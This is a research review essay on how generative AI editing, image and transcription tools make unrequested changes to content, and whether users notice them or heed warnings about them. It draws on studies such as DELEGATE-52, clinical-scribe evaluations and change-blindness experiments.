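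Some companies add a second picture to the sparkle icon to show what the feature is for. Gmail's "Help me write" has a pen with its sparkle, and Adobe's tool for removing things from photos has a sticking plaster. The plaster helps people find the tool, but it also suggests a small repair. Photoshop has used a plaster for years on a brush that patches blemishes. Removing a person from a photo is a larger change, because the software has to fill the space with a background that the camera never recorded.

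Designers disagree about whether to mark AI at all. Atlassian's *Icon*, a page of rules for the company's own products, tells designers to add a text label wherever the icon's meaning might not be obvious. Big Medium's *Your Sparkles Are Fizzling* argues for dropping the sparkle and presenting each feature by what it does, like any other feature. An accurate name for the action would address the confusion that Google found. "Revise text" is more informative than a sparkle, but users still can't tell from it whether the revision can change a citation. These studies all tested icons, and none compared names such as "Improve", "Rewrite" and "Fix" to see what people expect each one to change, so the part of the second step that concerns names remains a plausible guess.

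### Do people know that the software contains AI?

A user who doesn't realise that a button runs a generative model has little reason to expect more than a correction. Surveys suggest that many people don't know which of their everyday products contain AI. Gallup (2025) found that nearly all Americans regularly use such products and that almost two thirds don't realise it. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) puts the unaware share at 64%. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American adults for Samsung and reported that nine in ten use AI on their phones but only 38% realise it. Samsung sells phones with AI features, so it had an interest in showing that people already depend on them.

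These figures partly reflect what the pollsters counted as AI. Talker Research included weather alerts, automatic screen brightness and autocorrect. Not knowing that a weather alert uses AI can be harmless, and autocorrect doesn't generate new material such as citations.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% said they had heard at least a little about AI. Asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, far more than named anything else. Someone who pictures AI as a chatbot may not think of a button in a word processor, though Pew didn't ask about that. The full report, *Americans and AI 2026*, shows that people can be unsure about AI even on a page they have used for decades. Ten per cent were not sure whether they had read the AI summaries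 at the top of search results, while 60% said they read them and 30% said they didn't.

Knowing that AI is involved doesn't prevent the mistake, however. Bernstein knew that Copilot was an AI assistant, and the people in Google's studies recognised the sparkle, but they didn't know what the particular command could do.

### When the result looks finished

An experiment with office software gives some support to the third step, in which a polished result discourages checking. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) gave 16 people, none of them AI experts, tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline. Participants could ask two GPT-4 assistants for instructions. One also drew on the software's documentation and suggested better ways to phrase a question.

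That assistant gave more accurate and relevant answers, but the participants didn't notice the difference. They often followed instructions word for word even when the instructions were wrong, and many failed to finish their tasks. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to notice.

The experiment was about advice rather than edits. A person who follows a wrong instruction will eventually look for a menu item that isn't there. But an invented citation added by an edit causes no trouble while the user is working, so people probably catch fewer invented citations than wrong instructions.

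### Does it help to explain how the tool works?

If users misjudge what a tool did because their mental model of it is wrong, teaching them how it works may help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this teaching in *From Use to Oversight*. They distinguished a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how the system works inside. Earlier research gave them good reason to expect the structural model to help. For example, drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it did something unsafe.

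Forty-eight people with little knowledge of AI writing tools each wrote a cover letter for a customer service job. They had 15 minutes, plus another five if they wanted. When they pressed the Tab key, the program suggested up to five ways to continue the text, which they could insert or ignore. They could also type instructions, such as "use positive language". The researchers had set the program to include one grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

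Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the program. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the text already in the letter affects them. In a quiz afterwards, 79% of those who had seen the longer video knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the rest.

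In a pilot study with eight people, mistakes had appeared in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and in 11% of those that the structural group accepted. The main experiment came out the other way round:

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
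| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |
| Share of the final letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% | 0.305 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The second row comes to about two flawed suggestions in a 300-word letter for the functional group and three for the structural group. The structural group's finished letters also contained significantly more errors, as counted by the writing aid Grammarly. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how well the letters read apart from the errors.

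There are several reasons to treat the result with caution. The analysis of accepted mistakes was exploratory. The researchers did it to explain the errors in the letters, and they did not adjust for multiple comparisons. Two thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. After adjusting for native language, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on either measure of accepted mistakes (p = 0.132 and 0.073). Both groups also did much better than someone picking suggestions at random, who would have accepted a flawed one about 40% of the time.

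Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the program seem more competent, so people trusted it more than they should have. The higher rating for ease of use fits this idea, although the difference does not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for the ratings. They also mention that people with the structural explanation may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar. Alternatively, people may have been a little more tired after the longer video.

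The experiment doesn't support the idea that a short lesson on how language models work makes people more careful, but it's too small to establish that such a lesson makes them careless. Participants also had an easier task than Bernstein did. Anyone who knew English well could see the planted mistakes, and participants inserted each suggestion themselves, so they knew which words came from the program.

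The content of the lesson probably matters. A user of the "Improve writing" button benefits from knowing that a click can alter names, figures and citations, but doesn't need to know how a model picks the next word. The first kind of knowledge belongs in a functional model because it is about what the tool does, and neither video in the experiment taught anything like it.

The students in the Colab course got specific information of this sort, and many still held the wrong belief later. After the demonstration they wrote clearer requests, but they still used the AI to explain or criticise its results on fewer than half the occasions when Ma and colleagues thought it would have helped. These comparisons are rough, since the students also had much more time for the later assignments and an AI model did most of the classifying. Programming and data experience predicted better marks, while self-rated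 experience with AI did not. That makes sense if the main difficulty is checking a result, because checking takes knowledge of the subject.

Educating users is reasonable advice but weak on its own, at least when it means a single explanation before they start. Rismani and colleagues recommend putting more effort into the interface, for example by drawing attention to doubtful suggestions while users decide whether to accept them.

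### Building on what users already know

Designers also choose how familiar to make a new feature. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) offers six principles with four strategies each, drawn from a review of research and refined with designers at IBM. One strategy is to build on users' existing mental models and find out how they think about the application.

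People can use an "Improve writing" button at once if it sits where they have always gone to fix their writing. A wholly new interface would take time to learn, and some people would give up. But the familiar placement also leads people to expect that the feature will leave the facts unchanged, as the old tool did. The more a rewriting feature looks like a spelling checker, the more reasonable that expectation is.

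Weisz and colleagues partly guard against this. Under the same principle, designers should explain that a generative system can give different results for the same input, and the strategy includes evaluating what users believe. A team that moves the button into a familiar menu without this evaluation has followed only part of the advice. A simple evaluation could be to show people a paragraph before they click and ask which parts might change. If most leave out the citation, the design has preserved their mistaken expectation that it will stay the same.

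The advice has had little testing. Eighteen evaluators, nearly all designers, judged most of the principles against nine commercial products. They couldn't judge this strategy because an outsider can't tell from a finished product whether its makers studied their users. Two IBM product teams then tried the principles in their own work, which can show that a strategy is practical for designers but not that it gives users more accurate beliefs.

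### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

The research on pilots explains a good deal about generative features, but the two situations differ in ways that affect which lessons apply.

An airliner's autopilot has a fixed list of modes, and engineers can write down what each one does, but a generative feature accepts almost any instruction in ordinary language. Users describe the result they want and leave the method to the system, so there is no complete list for them to learn or for a program like Rushby's to search. Most of the mistakes described here also aren't strictly mode errors. The "Improve writing" button was in the same state before every click, and the user was wrong about what the command could do. Some of these tools do have modes. In Colab, the same question could get different answers in the chat panel and the code generator because the two had access to different information,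 so a student who typed it in the wrong place did make a mode error.

Generative features also tend to produce different results from the same input, which Weisz and colleagues call generative variability. Someone who tries to repeat a surprise may get a good paragraph and decide that the first result was a fluke. An autopilot, by contrast, should do the same thing each time given the same settings and flight conditions, so an instructor can reproduce a surprise in a simulator and teach pilots to expect it.

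Users of office software usually have no training in it, so they probably have at least as many gaps in their knowledge of it as experienced pilots had in their knowledge of the automation. But much of the pilots' trouble came from having to act within seconds, whereas Bernstein could have compared the revised passages with his own draft at any time before he filed the brief.

The most important difference between a document and an aircraft in flight is that the document stays where it is, which favours the user. As long as the old version survives, the user can compare it with the new one and undo the change. Knowing what the tool is doing at each moment therefore matters less than it does in a cockpit, and checking the result before passing it on matters more. But when an aircraft misses its altitude, the instruments soon show it and an alarm sounds. A document has no comparable warning,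 so an altered figure can sit for months until somebody happens to check it. Rismani and colleagues make a similar point about writing tools, whose failures can be subtle and often do no immediate harm. They add that developers often try to make writing as effortless as possible, which leaves users fewer moments to stop and look.

The user's advantage shrinks as tools do more on their own. Sanchez and colleagues note that AI systems increasingly act for people across files, applications and the web. If an agent rewrites a report and then emails it to a client, the user can restore the old file, but the client already has the new version.

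## How much do generative tools change beyond the request?

Controlled tests give some idea of how far generative tools go beyond a request. The results depend on the medium, how broad the instruction was, and what the researchers counted as a change.

### Edits to student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares edits by AI models with edits by human writers. In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, university students wrote the 86 essays used in the study, which were about self-driving cars. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, revise the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. They tried these instructions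 with and without the expert's comments.

The researchers compared the versions using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. Texts about similar things tend to get similar numbers. The researchers reduced each list to two coordinates, plotted each essay as a point, and measured how far the points moved after an edit. The students' own revisions moved the points a short way in various directions, while the models' general revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

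Grammar edits had a much smaller effect. When the models worked from the draft alone, the shift was 0.010 for Claude Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, on a map a few tenths of a unit wide. When the models also had the expert's comments, the shift was about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5 mini (0.042). Many of those comments were about claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the instruction to revise the grammar. The figures without comments are closer to what happens when someone presses a grammar button.

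The instruction for the "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," and these edits changed the essays far more than the grammar edits did. Measured with a second embedding model, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by about 0.04 and 0.05, while their "minimal" edits shifted them by 0.24 to 0.35. The "minimal" edits also used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, which made the essays less personal and could affect how readers see the writer. Someone who typed that instruction would expect a lot of new wording, so these results are weak evidence of what truly minimal edits would change.

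Even a small edit can change a writer's meaning. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, revising for grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reasoning and no longer supports the rest of the sentence, which still concludes that America isn't ready. The edit also removed "perhaps" from that conclusion.

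GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of another essay added a sentence about hackers causing collisions. It also ended with a recommendation to test self-driving cars further, which the student had not made. The student's own revision also added a passage about hackers, so the expert had probably asked for one, and the model may have been following that comment. The new recommendation is harder to explain this way.

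Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion even in minimal and grammar edits, but they give examples rather than a count. The students' revisions are also hard to compare with a grammar check, because the students were trying to improve their arguments. One student added whole paragraphs about lost jobs and inattentive passengers, which changed the content more than GPT-5 mini did when it revised the grammar of the same essay. But the student chose those changes and knew about them.

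### Do embeddings measure a change in meaning?

The reversed sentence about perks and cons shows how embeddings could miss a change in meaning. Both versions weigh the good and bad sides of self-driving cars in similar words, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. Replacing a student's casual phrases with formal ones could move an essay's embedding further, even if the claims stayed the same.

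Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this kind of measurement on documents that AI models had edited. They wrote programs to check the contents of each type of document, such as the quantities in a recipe, and compared the results with those of general-purpose similarity measures. On documents that had kept roughly their original length, one embedding model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the programs' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order. Embeddings tended to give high similarity scores even to documents that contained serious errors.

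Embeddings are therefore reasonable evidence that the models pushed essays towards a common style and set of themes, but weak evidence about whether a particular claim survived. Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with two embedding models, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation but doesn't remove a weakness that both share.

Counting how often each word appears avoids this problem, though it measures vocabulary and not meaning. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the "minimal" rewrites averaged about 0.6.

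### When writers choose how much help to take

The same researchers ran a trial in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it for little or none of their text and 27 relied on it heavily. Another AI model then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

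Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

The trial can't establish that the AI made people neutral, because access was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Many heavy users also wanted new text, so a neutral argument was not always an unrequested change.

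Abdulhai and colleagues also compared about 9,000 reviews of scientific papers that a detection program had classed as AI-written with the same number of human reviews. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13, and paid less attention to clarity. The reviewers' requests to the AI are unknown, so these figures can't show how far it went beyond them.

### Damage over a long series of edits

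Laban and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, wanted to know what happens when a user hands over a document for many large edits without checking the results. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking, crystallography and music notation. It relies on round trips, in which an edit and its inverse should restore the original. With an accounting ledger, a round trip can go like this:

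1. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the new ledger with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100%.

Each edit counts as one interaction, so a round trip has two. The score after *k* interactions, written RS@*k*, is the similarity between the original and the document after *k*/2 round trips. The program ignores harmless differences. In a recipe, it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal, but lowers the score if 200 g has become 800 g.

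The researchers tested 19 models on ten round trips each, rotating through several kinds of edit. The best three scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

After 20 interactions, the losses for these three models were 19.1%, 26.9% and 28.5%, an average of about 25%. The average across all 19 models was about 50%.

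Gemini's final score of 80.9% is a loss of 19.1 points over 20 interactions, or just under one point per interaction. If every interaction had kept the same share of what was left, that share would have been the twentieth root of 0.809, or about 98.9%, a loss of about 1.1% each time. A model that seems almost perfect on one edit can therefore do considerable damage over a long project.

But more than 80% of the total loss came from large failures, in which a single round trip lost at least 10 points. The last column counts the runs with at least one such failure, and about 62% of Gemini's runs had none. If the risk were the same each time, Gemini would have had roughly a 5% chance of a large failure on each round trip. As with the imaginary "Improve writing" button, a user could easily see nothing wrong in the first few edits.

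Weaker models mostly damaged documents by leaving things out, which a user may notice because the document shrinks. In documents edited by the Claude models, only about a quarter of the damage was missing material, and the rest was material that was still there but wrong.

Code fared much better than other documents. In the programming language Python, 17 of the 19 models finished with practically no loss, but Gemini reached 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Long documents were harder. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but at 59.9% on those ten times as long.

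### Why tools did not help

Four OpenAI models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though such tools can let a model change only part of a file instead of regenerating all of it. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%, and the average drop was about 6 points.

One reason is that the models often wrote out new files even though they had other options. GPT-5.1 relied on file writing in 81% of cases and on code in 15%. Using tools also gave the models more text to process, which tends to make them less accurate. The experiment shows that having tools is not enough, but it did not test methods that force a model to make small edits.

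### What the 25% does and doesn't measure

The researchers chose edits that reorganise a document and left out requests such as improving the style, because no instruction can reverse those exactly. Most grammar checks change much less than a reorganisation does, so it would be wrong to conclude that a writing aid damages 1% of a document each time someone fixes their grammar.

The score also doesn't separate unrequested changes from requested changes that the model did badly. If a model puts an expense in the wrong category and the amount then disappears in the merge, the score falls, even though sorting the expenses was part of the request. The score doesn't show which of the two edits caused a loss, either. DELEGATE-52 measures how much content survives heavy editing, and a low score is a good reason to check the result of a long project, but it doesn't measure how likely one light edit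 is to alter a citation.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) is Microsoft Research's response to discussion of the team's paper. Microsoft Research called the benchmark a stress test and pointed out that commercial products can add checks, specialised tools and human review. The experiment's simple set of tools does not represent such products. This is a fair limit on the result, but the note gives no scores for a product with those protections, and Microsoft sells AI tools for editing documents.

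Newer models probably lose less. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later in March 2026. The 25% figure is for the best models of early 2026.

### Measuring what stays the same in a picture

The main difficulty with pictures is separating the requested change from everything else. In an example from *Agent Banana* (2026), some image editors told to recolour a small blue cooler also changed its shape or position. Comparing the whole picture before and after would count the new colour as an error too, so most benchmarks try to leave out the area that was supposed to change.

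*GIE-Bench* (2025), which contains 1,080 pairs of pictures and instructions, does this in four steps:

1. It marks the object that the instruction is about.
2. It lines up the old and new pictures, in case the whole image has moved slightly.
3. It takes the difference in colour at every pixel outside the marked area, squares it and averages the results. This average is the mean squared error.
4. It reverses and rescales the errors so that scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better preservation.

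The measure gives every pixel equal weight, but people notice some changes more than others. Suppose a face fills 1% of the area that should stay the same, and the editor replaces it with a different face whose colour values differ by 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 20² = 4. Brightening every pixel by 2, which nobody would notice, gives the same error, 2² = 4.

*Edit-GRPO* (2026) instead reports the share of pixels outside the edit that stay nearly the same. With a wide enough tolerance, this measure would not count the slight brightening as a change, but the picture with the new face would still score 99%.

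An AI judge can weigh changes by how much people care about them, treating a changed face as serious and a slightly darker sky as trivial. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), an AI model receives the instruction, the original and edited pictures, and a checklist, and takes off up to five points for each item. The judge can make mistakes, and a checklist is only useful if it includes the detail that changed.

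Graphics and charts allow a stricter test, because a program can produce the correct result for comparison. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) uses 1,740 edits to graphics, charts, web pages and slides, and checks whether each change stayed inside the permitted area. It scores the requested edit separately, because a tool that changes almost nothing would also preserve almost everything outside that area.

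Repeated edits are harder to test. According to *ACEdit* (2026), earlier benchmarks mostly chained three to five edits, too few for gradual changes to build up. *ACEdit* chains ten and uses an AI judge to rate how well the final picture keeps everything the instructions did not mention.

Laban and colleagues also tested nine image models on round trips with six photographs, telling each model to "change as little as possible apart from what is explicitly requested". The best score was 63.2% after one edit and its reversal, and no model scored above about 30% after 20 interactions. They concluded that image models do far more damage than text models.

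The comparison is not entirely fair. Some of the edits repainted a photo in the style of Van Gogh, and the model then had to restore the photo from the painting alone. The painting lacks the photo's fine details, so even a perfect editor could not restore them all. The picture scores also compare colours and shapes, while the text scores compare contents. Still, the picture scores show that typing another instruction to reverse an edit is a poor substitute for keeping the original file.

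### Invented words in transcripts

Speech recognition systems can mishear words, and generative ones can also write sentences that nobody said. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) illustrates the difference with hypothetical examples. Turning "A millimeter" into "Miller made her" is a mishearing, but the system has invented the advice if a doctor recommends paracetamol and rest and the transcript has amoxicillin and immediate surgery.

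The best-known figures come from Koenecke and colleagues' 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that about 1% of the study's transcripts contained unsupported content, and that about 38% of those cases, or roughly one transcript in 260, were potentially harmful or misleading. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses.

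Whisper seems especially prone to inventing text from silence or background noise. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of it was repetitive filler or phrases typical of subtitles. The paper lists the most common inventions so that software can remove them, but such a list can't catch a plausible invented sentence about a patient.

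Medical scribes transcribe a consultation and then use the transcript to write a clinical note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that mistakes in the transcript carry over into the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some with actors as patients and some written for the study, and obtained 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important. Of these, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

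About 29% of the findings were additions, 34% were wrong information and 23% were omissions. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. One note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In another consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld aspirin the patient needed.

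The researchers gave the scribes no patient records, so some invented names and dates might not occur in a hospital that fills in those details automatically. Not counting these two kinds of error, 24.8% of notes had a failure.

The result also depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample again with different instructions and models, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 findings they checked between them, but also judged that all 13 possible errors rejected by the AI reviewers were real. The strict count therefore probably leaves out many real errors.

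Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. That rate is per sentence, so if a note had 25 sentences and each carried that risk independently, about 31% of notes would contain an invention (1 − 0.9853^25). They also cite a company's evaluation of its own product, by Palm and colleagues, which reported inventions in 31% of AI notes, compared with a baseline of 20% in notes written by physicians.

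### Comparing text, pictures and speech

These figures can't rank the media from safest to most dangerous, because each one counts something different:

| Task | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar edits to essays (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Movement on a map of embeddings | Small, but with at least one reversed argument |
| Twenty heavy edits to a document (Laban and colleagues) | Content lost or altered | About 25% for the best three models |
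| One picture edit and its reversal (Laban and colleagues) | Difference from the original in colour and structure | At least 37% |
| Medical notes from speech (Fox and colleagues) | Notes with at least one verified failure | 31%, including omissions |

Small unrequested changes are probably most common in pictures, because many editing tools redraw the whole image, though most of these changes won't matter to anyone. Light text edits change less, but changing a few words can reverse an argument. Errors in medical notes have the clearest potential for physical harm, since one wrong drug name can affect a patient's treatment.

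The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to how serious the changes are. How easily users can check them also matters. A doctor who wants to check a whole note against the recording, for example, has to listen to the consultation again.

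## Do users notice unrequested changes, and do warnings help?

People often miss a large change between two views of the same thing if nothing draws their attention to it. Psychologists call this change blindness. In a classic experiment, *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) used 48 colour photographs of real scenes. Each had a second version in which one object had moved, changed colour, appeared or disappeared. The two versions alternated, with a blank grey field shown for 80 milliseconds between them. Viewers knew that something would change and pressed a key when they saw what it was.

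Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to something that people usually mention when they describe the scene. They took 10.9 seconds on average to find other changes, even though these covered a slightly larger area, and in some pictures they needed more than 50 seconds. When the researchers removed the blank fields, the average fell to 0.9 seconds.

An abrupt change normally causes a flicker of movement that attracts attention. The blank fields made the whole picture flicker, so viewers had to search it piece by piece. In another version of the experiment, a word on the screen told viewers beforehand which part would change, and they found the change much faster. The changes were therefore easy to see for someone who knew where to look, but viewers who knew only that something would change searched for seconds.

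Rensink and colleagues proposed that a new picture overwrites whatever the viewer wasn't paying attention to in the old one. Researchers still disagree about this. According to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, some think viewers never store enough detail, while others think they store it but soon lose it.

### Changes on a computer display

In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) tested 18 students on a digital map that the US Army used in the field. The map never showed more than two icons, and the students had learned which kinds of change to report. They noticed every icon that appeared or disappeared but missed about a quarter of the changes from one type of vehicle to another. When the two vehicle symbols looked most alike, the students noticed only 53% of the changes.

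The students also sometimes had to do a small job in other windows, such as sending a message. When an icon changed just as they finished the job, they noticed the change only about half the time. Durlach and Chen suggested that the system should tell operators what had changed during an interruption.

DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues found similar problems on a naval display with eight objects (*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, 2004). On nearly a third of the trials, people needed two or more attempts to identify the changed object. On 15% of the trials, they made three wrong choices and after that did no better than guessing.

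A generative feature that rewrites a whole page creates much the same conditions, because all the text changes at once and no single word stands out. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* lists many simultaneous changes among the circumstances in which people miss a change. It also lists very slow change, which resembles the effect of a long series of small edits to a document. The user's task is also harder than that of Rensink's viewers in one respect, because the viewers saw both versions repeatedly, while the user sees the switch once and then has only the new version.

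In other respects the user is better off, since they may know the text well and can read it as slowly as they like. But *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), which adapted this kind of test to written language, concluded that readers don't always take in the full meaning of every word. How much detail they take in depends on what the sentence emphasises. Someone checking whether a paragraph flows better probably pays little attention to the year in a citation.

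The same difficulty arises with photos. Once an app has replaced a picture, a user can check whether a face has changed only by remembering the old face or finding the original file. None of these experiments involved generative software, so they can explain why a user might miss a change but not how often users do.

### Writers who accepted the AI's version

Much larger experiments have looked at what people do with AI text when they are explicitly asked to check it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) first asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

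One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then produced its own paragraph from the rating, the list of reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers asked each writer to edit the AI version until it reflected the writer's opinion. Writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, preferred their own in about 16%, and liked both equally in the rest.

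Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text and its writer. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident when they used the AI version. They also seemed clearer (9.5 points), more informative (23.4 points) and less angry (3.7 points). Readers guessed that they were better educated and had higher incomes. These figures include any edits the writers made and exclude cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph.

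In about two thirds of cases, the AI model never received the writer's paragraph, so it wrote new text instead of editing. Readers' ratings shifted less when it did receive the paragraph. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. The shift was 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it, although "rewrite" sounds like the bigger change.

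Writers did not want all of these effects, though many had just chosen text that made their writing seem clearer and their politics seem more extreme. When the researchers asked how acceptable each effect would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, seeming clearer scored 80.8 and seeming more politically extreme scored 35.0.

### What happened when writers got a warning

Röttger and colleagues tested whether telling writers about AI's effects helps by repeating the procedure with 669 new writers. Most of them saw a pop-up message, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. One group read about effects that writers tend to dislike, for example that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another group read about effects that writers tend to like, such as clearer writing, and a third read about both.

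The warnings had no reliable effect. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs, and 57.8% of the AI paragraphs were preferred to the writer's own. Results did not differ significantly in any of the three groups that saw a message.

The experiment makes a large benefit from the warning unlikely, but it can't rule out that the warning persuaded a few more people to edit. The group that read only about unwelcome effects had 154 writers, and the group without a message had about 170. With three paragraphs per writer, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for the difference in editing and six for the difference in preference. The true margins are probably wider, because one person's three decisions tend to be alike.

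The writers also had little at stake. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check more carefully when their job or reputation depends on the text. On the other hand, the writers had an explicit instruction to edit, which ordinary users of a writing aid don't get.

### Trying to fix the text instead

If a warning doesn't help, a developer could try to stop the AI from exaggerating. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with another 769 writers. In this experiment, the models always worked from the list of reasons, because the exaggeration had been strongest there.

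The simpler method was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, telling it that AI help makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's position. Compared with writers' own paragraphs, the AI paragraphs made them seem 7.4 points more extreme without the added text and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a reduction that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

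The other method, reranking, means generating several versions and choosing one by a set rule. It used two reward models, which are AI models trained to predict human ratings. They had learned from the readers' ratings in the main experiment. The method worked as follows:

1. One reward model read the writer's list of reasons and predicted the political position that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph, from 0 to 100.
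2. The writing model produced ten possible paragraphs.
3. The other reward model predicted the position that readers would see in each of these.
4. The program measured how far each prediction lay from the neutral midpoint of 50 and compared this distance with the writer's own.
5. It multiplied the difference by 0.688 if the AI paragraph seemed more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it seemed more moderate, then chose the paragraph with the lowest result.

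The two weights reflect the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of error. Suppose the writer's position is 70 on a scale where 50 is the middle. A paragraph at 78 is 8 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 0.688 × 8 = 5.5. A paragraph at 60 is 10 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 0.448 × 10 = 4.5. The program would therefore choose the paragraph at 60, even though it is further from the writer's position.

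Reranking cut the exaggeration by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without any intervention. The effects writers liked also shrank. The boosts to how confident and how clear they seemed each fell by about 27%, and the boost to how knowledgeable they seemed fell by about 17%.

Readers who find a writer more extreme usually also find the writer more confident and clearer, so these qualities are hard to separate. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to offer the more faithful version, since users like it less. That seems right for a company that judges its writing tool by how often people accept the output, but someone who is responsible for the text might prefer the more faithful version.

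### Did writers miss the change, or accept it?

Someone might keep a paragraph that misrepresents them because they don't notice the misrepresentation, or because they notice it and decide that the clearer writing is worth it. Röttger and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that ignorance is unlikely to be the reason, because writers who had read about the problem behaved like everyone else.

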